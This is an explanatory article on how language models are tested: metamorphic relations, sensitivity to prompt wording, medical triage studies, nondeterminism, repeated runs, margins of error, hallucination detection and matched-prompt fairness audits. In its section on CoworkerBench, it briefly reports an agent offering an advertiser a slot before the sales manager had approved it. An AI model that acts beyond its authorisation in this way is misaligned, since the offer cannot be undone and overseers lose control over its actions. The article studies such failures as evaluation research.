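The transformation and the comparison are both exact for the sine program, but neither is exact for language. "Replace a word with a synonym" leaves many choices to whoever implements it, and Cho and colleagues found that faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. One relation misspells a word and requires the same answer. It once turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and failing to answer the second question is hardly a defect in the model being tested. A language model, Hermes 2, carried out the more complicated transformations,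 including the paraphrases, so some of the transformation errors came from Hermes 2.

Whether a relation is valid can also depend on the form of the answer. Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not change the output of a program that only labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Cho and colleagues used a numerical sentiment score and note that replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise it.

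Some relations are themselves wrong. One from Racharak and colleagues requires the answer to reverse when the question is negated. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?". The two negatives cancel out, so the right answer to both questions is no, and a model that answered both correctly would fail the test.

The remaining problems come from comparing the outputs. For inference, LLMorph only checks whether two labels match, and the inspectors found no false alarms from that comparison. For free text, a small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. LLMorph counts two answers as equivalent if the similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. Any such threshold misjudges some pairs. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false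 alarms arose because the comparison did not recognise that "unknown" and a differently worded reply meant the same thing. In the relationship task, a model might call Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in the other, which are both true but have a low similarity score.

Cho and colleagues found that false alarms made up between 0% and 70% of the violations, depending on the relation and the task. A developer can therefore save a lot of reading by starting with the relations that have proved reliable. Developers can also use the violation rate without reading the cases. If the rate jumps after an update to the model or its prompt, something has probably got worse, because false alarms should be about as common as before.

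### Errors that stay the same

Metamorphic testing can't detect an answer that is wrong in the same way every time. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably give that answer however the question is worded, and so pass every paraphrase test.

In the table above, the source answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests. In about 27% of the tests, it was wrong but the relation still held, so the method did not flag nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers. The relationship task inflates both figures because its data accepted only one answer where several could be right. But the method missed a similar share of wrong source answers in the other three tasks, roughly 70–90%, so a low violation rate is poor evidence that a model is correct.

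Consistent answers to related prompts are better evidence of robustness than of correctness, because a robustness test is a metamorphic test in which the change to the input should not change the answer. Testers look for unequal treatment in the same way, by swapping the demographic details of the person described in the prompt.

### Typos, formatting and irrelevant text

Several of the relations in Cho and colleagues' study are robustness tests. The rates below combine the three models and still include false alarms.

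| Change to the input | Tests in which the relation failed |
|---|---|
| Keyboard slips | 21% |
| Misspelled words | 20% |
| Synonyms | 19% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Added spaces | 12% |
| Irrelevant sentence at the end | 11% |
| Changed capitals | 10% |

Cho and colleagues describe a case in which added spaces made GPT-4o answer incorrectly. The model received a short text saying that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. The instructions were to use only that text and to answer "unknown" if it did not contain the answer. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". When the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque", which is wrong because the text describes a cirque as the place where a glacier forms.

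Cho and colleagues changed only the text that the model had to work on and kept the instructions fixed. Other researchers keep the questions fixed and reword or reformat the instructions to measure prompt sensitivity. Older models could be very sensitive to such changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, reports that subtle changes of format moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points when the prompt included a few worked examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the larger Llama 2 70B, which scored as low as 9%.

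The content around a question can also affect the answer. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews findings that inserting unrelated text into school maths problems significantly reduces accuracy, as do minor typing errors in benchmark questions. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can change which one a model picks, and some models favour particular options. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

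### Is the model or the scoring at fault?

Hua and colleagues doubted that models trained to follow many kinds of instructions could be so fragile, and suspected that the scoring was at fault. Many earlier studies used rigid scoring methods. One method searches the reply for an answer in an expected format, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Another, log-likelihood scoring, takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without using a written reply.

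The researchers gave seven models six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. They scored most of the results in two ways: with the rigid methods, and with a second language model that had the correct answer and judged whether the reply meant the same. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also prints a range of 0.17, or 17 points, under the judge. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 0.017 may be what was meant.)

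The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time. On a mathematics benchmark, rigid scoring was already about as stable as the model judge, because the scoring program could detect when two expressions were equivalent. These results are strong evidence that much of the reported sensitivity came from scorers that marked right answers as wrong.

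But Hua and colleagues' own data also show that part of the problem lies in the models. They had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 12% of the questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers had set the models to choose the most probable word each time, so chance should account for little of this variation.

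Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That seems too generous, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. If a new wording makes ten answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change and the robustness measure r is zero, even though 20 answers have changed. Developers need such averages to compare models, but the individual changes matter to someone who asks a single question.

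Research from 2026 has not settled whether larger and better models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested this and found that the sensitivity of frontier models was qualitatively similar to that of smaller open ones. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* finds that the relationship between a model's size and its robustness depends on the task. Neither result implies that current models' scores swing by 76 points. Most likely, the huge swings in average scores came from older models and rigid scorers, while individual answers still change with the prompt.

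*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that a study publish its exact template, the model settings, how it ordered the items, how many prompt variants it tried and how it combined the results. If a ranking reverses under reasonable variants, the study should report the reversal instead of settling on one ranking. Reporting these details takes little work compared with running the benchmark, and a score from a single template is hard to interpret without them.

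### Changes of style in patients' messages

A changed answer matters more when it concerns whether someone should see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They inserted typos or extra spaces, added exclamation marks, put everything into capitals or lower case, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, and swapped or removed references to the patient's gender. The colourful and uncertain versions imitated dramatic or anxious patients, and the typos and spaces imitated people with limited English or little experience of computers.

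The messages came from 147 posts on a medical forum and 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4. Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medical use, answered each version. One of the four, the small model Llama 3 8B, then read all the replies and recorded whether they advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a lab test or something similar.

Models can change their advice by chance, so the researchers also sent them the unedited messages repeatedly and counted how often the advice changed. The figures below are percentage-point increases over that baseline.

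| Edit | Change in advice on managing at home | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The errors in the last column are cases in which the model switched to recommending care at home after the edit, although clinicians thought the patient needed more care. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed these errors.

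MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (2025) describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home. In the underlying paper, that figure is the rate of recommendations that changed in either direction. The paper reports a shift of about 5 percentage points towards managing at home.

Colourful and uncertain language may carry medical information, since a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom. Llama 3 8B rewrote these messages and may have altered more than the tone. The same model also classified the replies, including its own. These doubts do not apply to the edits in the same way. A simple script inserted the extra spaces, which carry no medical information, and they still changed the advice. MIT News also mentions follow-up work in which such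 edits did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

The researchers then tried seven of the edits on 1,333 cases in which an AI system played the patient and the model had to diagnose it. Accuracy fell by about 7.6 points in conversations of several turns and by 7.5 points when the models read the same cases as written descriptions. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse, but the difference from the earlier result may have more to do with the cases and the task. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects need checking on current ones.

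### The ChatGPT Health test

ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety test of it in *Nature Medicine* the following month. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The team then presented each scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether there were barriers to care such as a lack of insurance.

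The design combines an answer key with metamorphic relations. A friend's remark that it's probably nothing doesn't make an asthma attack less urgent, so the model should give the same advice with and without the remark. The answer key catches advice that is consistently wrong, which a relation can't do.

In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

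Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the source of this figure, more precisely 51.6% (33 of 64 responses), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The 64 responses came from the only four of the 60 scenarios whose sole accepted answer was "emergency department now", each tested under the 16 conditions. Two of the four described asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma pair produced 28 of the 33 failures, so the headline rate rests largely on one illness. The 16 variants of each scenario are also much less informative than 16 different patients would be.

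The original test also had an unusual format, in which the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and was told not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the 60 scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original prompt and three variants with the same medical facts. Two language models matched the advice in free-text answers to one of the four letters.

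| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 scenarios | Under-triaged, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy over all 60 scenarios varied by less than six points, but the highest rate of under-triage for the emergencies was three times the lowest. Every under-triaged free-text answer counted as C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours. The scale had no letter for the advice these answers typically gave, which was to get seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high.

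Choosing a letter did not always help the models. In a separate experiment with a new asthma case, which language models generated under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 correctly recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 0 and 25. Two Claude models were correct in every run in both formats. The direction of the format's effect therefore depends on the case and the model, so no fixed correction can remove the effect.

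The conditions from the original study also had uneven effects. On the symptom-only versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care under all 16 conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so under only seven for asthma and nine for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when the prompt included someone playing down the symptoms. These changes in its answers clearly violate the relation, although some of the variation could be due to chance.

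These results don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. Because each format produced a new response, they also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. In every format, most responses to the symptom-only asthma scenario were still scored as under-triage. But the physician who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that the scenario clearly called for the emergency department, so part of the measured failure may reflect disagreement about the answer key.

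In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. A test that stops after one message can't show what the model would have recommended next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before its advice is scored.

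## Running the same test many times

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so testers need to run a test repeatedly to learn how often the model passes it.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

A model generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

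A model that always picks the most likely next token often still gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a different order can change which one has the higher probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Everything the model writes after that token can then be different.

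Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The lab sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

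When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate trial for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

Testers who use a commercial model can rarely control any of this. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, makes the sampling repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this does not remove the effects of rounding and batching. Many reasoning models do not let users set the temperature. Providers also change their systems without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers report the model version,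 the settings and the date of each study.

### How often the result changes

Different wording is harmless if the answer is still right, as in the Feynman example. Yuan and colleagues measured how much test scores varied when they ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation was about one point. More precise arithmetic reduced both almost to zero.

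Cho and colleagues concluded that run-to-run variation was not a major concern in their metamorphic tests. They reran each of the 99,099 tests that had ended in a violation nine times. Counting the original run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten.

That supports a narrow version of their conclusion, that most of the violations were not flukes. But 38% of the tests failed in no more than half of the runs, so a single run would often have missed them. Cho and colleagues repeated only the tests that had failed, so their figures do not show how many passing tests would have failed on another try. Repetition also did not separate real faults from false alarms. In the sample they inspected, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

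Other studies suggest that the size of the problem depends heavily on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 short tasks that required calling a software tool with the right arguments. *WatchPoint* (2026) covers web programming, and *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) covers operating particle physics software. Two more studies tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent operated a computer, and in *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents did office work among simulated colleagues.

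| Study | Runs per task | Tasks with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, three models | 10 | 0.7–2.7% |
| *WatchPoint*, one model | 2 | 11.5% |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2*, ten models | 5 | 17.5% |
| Barres and colleagues, best agent | 3 | 34% |
| *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, one agent | 10 | about 42% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a result has more chances to change over ten runs than over two. But the first two studies both used temperature zero, and results on the web programming tasks changed far more often over two runs than results on the short tasks did over ten. Results on long tasks probably vary more because each step depends on the ones before it. For the short tasks, rewording the prompt changed individual results much more than repeating it did.

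Average scores can hide this variation. In *HEPToolBench 1.2*, the models' average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 49 of the 280 model-task combinations passed in some runs and failed in others.

### Single-run and aggregated oracles

Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish two kinds of oracle. An atomic oracle judges a single run, as in ordinary software testing. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle to several runs of the same test and combines the results into one verdict.

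How to combine the results of repeated runs depends on the requirement. When a model must reply in JSON, a strict format for passing data between programs, one malformed reply can break the program that reads it. Dobslaw and colleagues would therefore pass the model only if every reply is valid. For a softer requirement such as politeness, they suggest that a majority of polite replies could be enough.

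Requiring every run to pass and requiring a majority to pass can give opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. If a model meets a requirement 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten runs, but a more than 99% chance of passing at least six. Passing every run also gets harder as the number of runs grows, so the stricter rule means little until the tester fixes that number.

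Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source testing tools in 2025 and found that none could combine the results of repeated runs of one input. A tool might report that 70% of replies were polite, but that figure is calculated across different inputs. The model could be rude every time in response to 30% of prompts, or it could be rude 30% of the time whatever the prompt, and a developer would look for the cause in a different place in each case.

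### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers who test agents use two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If p is the chance of solving a particular task in one run, the expected values for that task are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that has a reliable set of tests. Pass^k is the better measure when the first attempt takes effect immediately.

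In one task from Barres and colleagues, the agent plays a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. The agent must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at maximum effort, passed one of three runs and made the offer too early in the other two. In one of those two, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

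Over all 100 tasks, this agent had a success rate of 68.2% on a single run. In three runs, it solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time. If every task had a 68.2% chance of success, the formulas would give about 97% solved at least once and 32% every time. The real figures are closer together because the tasks differ in difficulty. The agent never solved 16% of them and had mixed results on 34%.

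Some of that variation may come from the test itself. Another language model, with random sampling switched on, played the colleagues and graded the runs, so the agent did not face exactly the same situation each time. The tasks are harder than a random sample of office work because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)². The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

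Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that fails every task has perfect consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Consistency also falls when an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, even though the agent has improved.

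### The margin of error

A model can pass a test many times in a row and still fail it occasionally. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A tester who sees no failures in 300 such runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. If all the runs use one prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt.

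For a test with many questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those that the tester might have asked. If s is the share that the model answers correctly and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval is s ± 1.96 × SE. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and so a margin of about ±3.5 points.

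The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. If a model always got either all or none of a passage's questions right, 500 questions about 100 passages would contain no more information than 100 questions, and the margin of error would grow from 3.5 to 7.8 points. Miller gives a correction that accounts for how closely the results for the same passage agree. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it made the standard error about three times as large.

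Answers to the same question are related too. Ten runs of 500 questions do not amount to 5,000 questions, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating them that way makes significance tests unreliable. Miller's remedy is to average the runs for each question first. With K runs per question, the variance of the overall score is then

(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between runs of one question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a low ceiling on the benefit for one programming benchmark, partly because most problems were either very easy or very hard for the model.

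Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce W, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions where that chance was above one half and always gets the others wrong. This triples V from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

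Mistakes in these calculations seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. Correct margins of error would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 415, a lead of three percentage points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of about ±4.8 points for the difference, so B's lead could easily be due to chance.

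But both models answered the same questions, and many of those were easy for both or hard for both. Only the questions that one model alone got right help show which is better. If B alone was right on 25 and A alone on 10, the margin of error for the difference shrinks to about ±2.3 points, and B's lead is statistically significant. If B alone was right on 65 and A alone on 50, the margin is about ±4.2 points, and the lead is not significant. The two overall scores are the same in both cases, so others can make this comparison only if developers publish results for each question.

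In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applied the method to many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

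Averaging over repeated runs helps more when comparing two models on the same questions than when measuring a single score. If the same questions are hard for both models, pairing their results cancels much of the variation in difficulty, leaving mostly variation between runs. Wang found this pattern in most of the tests.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Repeated runs can also reveal likely mistakes when there is no answer key. If a model gives several incompatible answers to a factual question, at most one can be right. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

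The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure that counts meanings instead of wordings. The tester asks the question several times, usually ten, and a language model checks which answers imply each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group because each follows from the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

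H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is about 0.90. If all ten agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. This version needs only the text of the answers, while another also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. For longer texts, they had a language model split a biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then asked the original model those questions several times and checked whether its answers agreed with the claim.

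Entropy can be high even when a model's answers are correct. When asked for the launch date of a television service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put the two forms into different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Questions with several good answers would cause the same problem.

The more serious weakness is that comparing repeated answers does not reveal errors the model makes every time. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such errors, which include common misconceptions learned from the training data.

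Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined such errors in five pairs of small open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. On 22,267 factual questions, the instruction-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence as the base models did. When the researchers asked for ten new answers to the questions behind these errors, 68.4% of the errors came back identically. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on the base models and 0.51, about chance level, on the instruction-trained ones.

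That last figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. The experiment focused on confident errors, which are the hardest for this method to catch but made up only about 5–16% of the instruction-trained models' errors. Farquhar and colleagues also used models with further training and got scores close to 0.8. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counted all of another small model's hallucinations on one set of questions and found that about 12% were identical in all ten answers.

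These studies used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the share of repeated errors in current products could be quite different. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to check an answer, but consistent answers also need checking because a model can repeat the same error.

### How much testing is enough

Software engineers have long measured how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that run in at least one test, and branch coverage is the share of its either-or decisions that the tests take in both directions. These measures are of little use for a language model, because the same code runs whether the prompt is about chest pain or cooking, and a single prompt can exercise nearly all of it.

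For neural networks, researchers proposed a replacement called neuron coverage, the share of internal units that become active above a chosen level in at least one test. But one unit can respond to many unrelated kinds of text, so activating it with a recipe does not test how the model handles a question about chest pain. A varied set of documents could also produce high coverage without anyone checking any of the model's answers.

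Agents add ordinary code around the model, and code coverage can still show whether the tests reach that code. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that code coverage misses the choices that matter most, such as which tools the agent uses and in what order. They propose measuring coverage of behaviour instead, across types of prompt, patterns of tool use, sequences of steps, states of memory and effects on other systems. For an agent that issues refunds, a tester might list valid claims, late claims, missing receipts and a payment system that stops responding, and check that the tests include each one alone and in combination.

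No accepted standard for this exists yet. According to Huo and colleagues, developers use their own judgement to pick unusual cases, group real users' queries by topic, inspect a sample of runs and set a failure rate they can accept. A list of situations can also omit one that later causes trouble, and there is no fixed total of situations to measure coverage against, as there is with lines of code.

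The mutation score, another older measure, transfers better to language models. Engineers plant faults in a program and count how many the tests catch. Barres and colleagues similarly wrote about seven deliberately wrong ways to do each of their office tasks. They found that 92.8% of the checks rejected at least one of these wrong versions, which is good evidence that most checks can detect a mistake.

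A tester with a limited budget must also choose between testing more situations and running each one more times. When the goal is an average score, Miller's variance formula shows that more situations give a more precise estimate. In his example with evenly spread difficulty, 1,000 questions asked once give a margin of about ±3.1 points, while 100 questions asked ten times give about ±6.2. Repeated runs are worthwhile when new questions are scarce or when one particular failure would be expensive. To show that an agent issues an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1% of late claims, a tester needs about 300 runs on late claims without a failure, however well the agent does on other tasks. If the requirement is that it must never happen, the tester can stop at the first failure, because the agent has already failed to meet the requirement.

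## Matched prompts for detecting unequal treatment

Matched prompts are identical except for one attribute of the person they describe, such as sex or ethnicity. If a model recommends an interview for an applicant named Greg but rejects the same application under the name Jamal, that is a sign of unequal treatment, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserved the interview. Researchers tested human employers this way long before they tested language models. An influential example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2003 field experiment on discrimination in the American labour market.

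### Themis and two measures of discrimination

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that automates such audits for decision software. It generates random inputs, changes a protected attribute such as race, and checks whether the decision changes. The paper's running example is a bank's program that grants or refuses loans using each applicant's age, race, income, savings and a few other facts.

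Themis can compute two scores. The group discrimination score is the gap between the highest and lowest group approval rates. If the program approves 40% of applicants over 40 and 30% of younger ones, the score for age is 10 percentage points. A score of zero means demographic parity. The causal discrimination score is the share of applicants whose decision would change if only the protected attribute changed. This is a simple version of counterfactual fairness, since Themis doesn't change other facts that the attribute might have influenced, such as income.

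A program can discriminate even when its group score is zero. Suppose the bank has applicants of two imaginary races, green and purple, and the program approves a random 30% of the purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but if savings are distributed alike in both groups, changing an applicant's race would change the decision 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). A program with a causal score of zero must also have a group score of zero, because Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score is always at least as high as the group score.

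Group scores can also miss discrimination against a combination of attributes. Suppose the four combinations of race and age are equally common, and the program approves 40% of older green and younger purple applicants but 20% of everyone else. Each race then has an approval rate of 30%, and so does each age group. The score is zero for race and for age, but 20 points for the two together. Adding an attribute to a combination never lowers its score, so once Themis finds that a program discriminates by race, it can skip every combination that includes race. Skipping them made its test suites 100 to 1,000 times smaller on average.

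Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 versions of financial decision software, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some of those 12 still discriminated, in the worst case on 98% of one class of inputs.

Matched prompts that differ in only one attribute do not reveal discrimination through a proxy. In 2016, Amazon used software to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race as an input, but it left out minority neighbourhoods because race was correlated with the inputs it did use. A test that changed only race would have found nothing. Similarly, a model that marks down gaps in employment will treat identical résumés from a man and a woman alike, even if women in the real applicant pool have more gaps. To detect this, the tester has to compare outcomes between groups of realistic applicants.

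### Designing a test for a language model

The tester chooses a decision to measure, such as whether to interview an applicant, then writes a template with a gap for the person's identity. The decision should be one that could go either way, because a model that rejects everyone will pass any matched test, however biased it would be in a less selective process. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one hiring test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate.

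Next, the tester decides how to signal identity. A name is realistic but ambiguous. Replacing "Khadija" with "Teresa" changes the likely religion, but may also change the ethnicity, age and social class the model infers. Stating the attribute is clearer but can look odd. A user who asks about the skills of "a Catholic engineer" presumably mentions the religion for a reason, and a helpful model may respond to it. The tester must also decide whether the attribute belongs to the person described or the person asking, since a model could treat the two differently.

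Everything else must stay the same, apart from necessary changes such as pronouns, so a simple script is a safer way to fill the gap than a language model.

The last step before comparing the versions is to run identical prompts more than once. If a model outputs "yes" to a prompt with probability p, two runs will give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 95%. A tester who changed the name and saw 9.5% of decisions change would have no evidence that the name mattered.

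### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

A tester might run 1,000 applications through a model twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B.

| | B invited | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A invited** | 400 | 60 |
| **A rejected** | 40 | 500 |

The model invites 46% of the A versions and 44% of the B versions, so the average gap is 2 points. But the decision differs in 100 pairs, or 10%. The average gap is much smaller because most of these differences cancel out.

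To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester uses only the 100 discordant pairs, for the same reason that only the questions on which two models differ help to show which model is better. If names made no difference, about half of these pairs should favour A. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 40)²/100 = 4,

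which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while an exact calculation gives 0.057, just over it. The evidence is borderline, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 4 points. A gap of 2 points would still matter in a large enough system. With a million applicants in each group, it would amount to 20,000 interviews.

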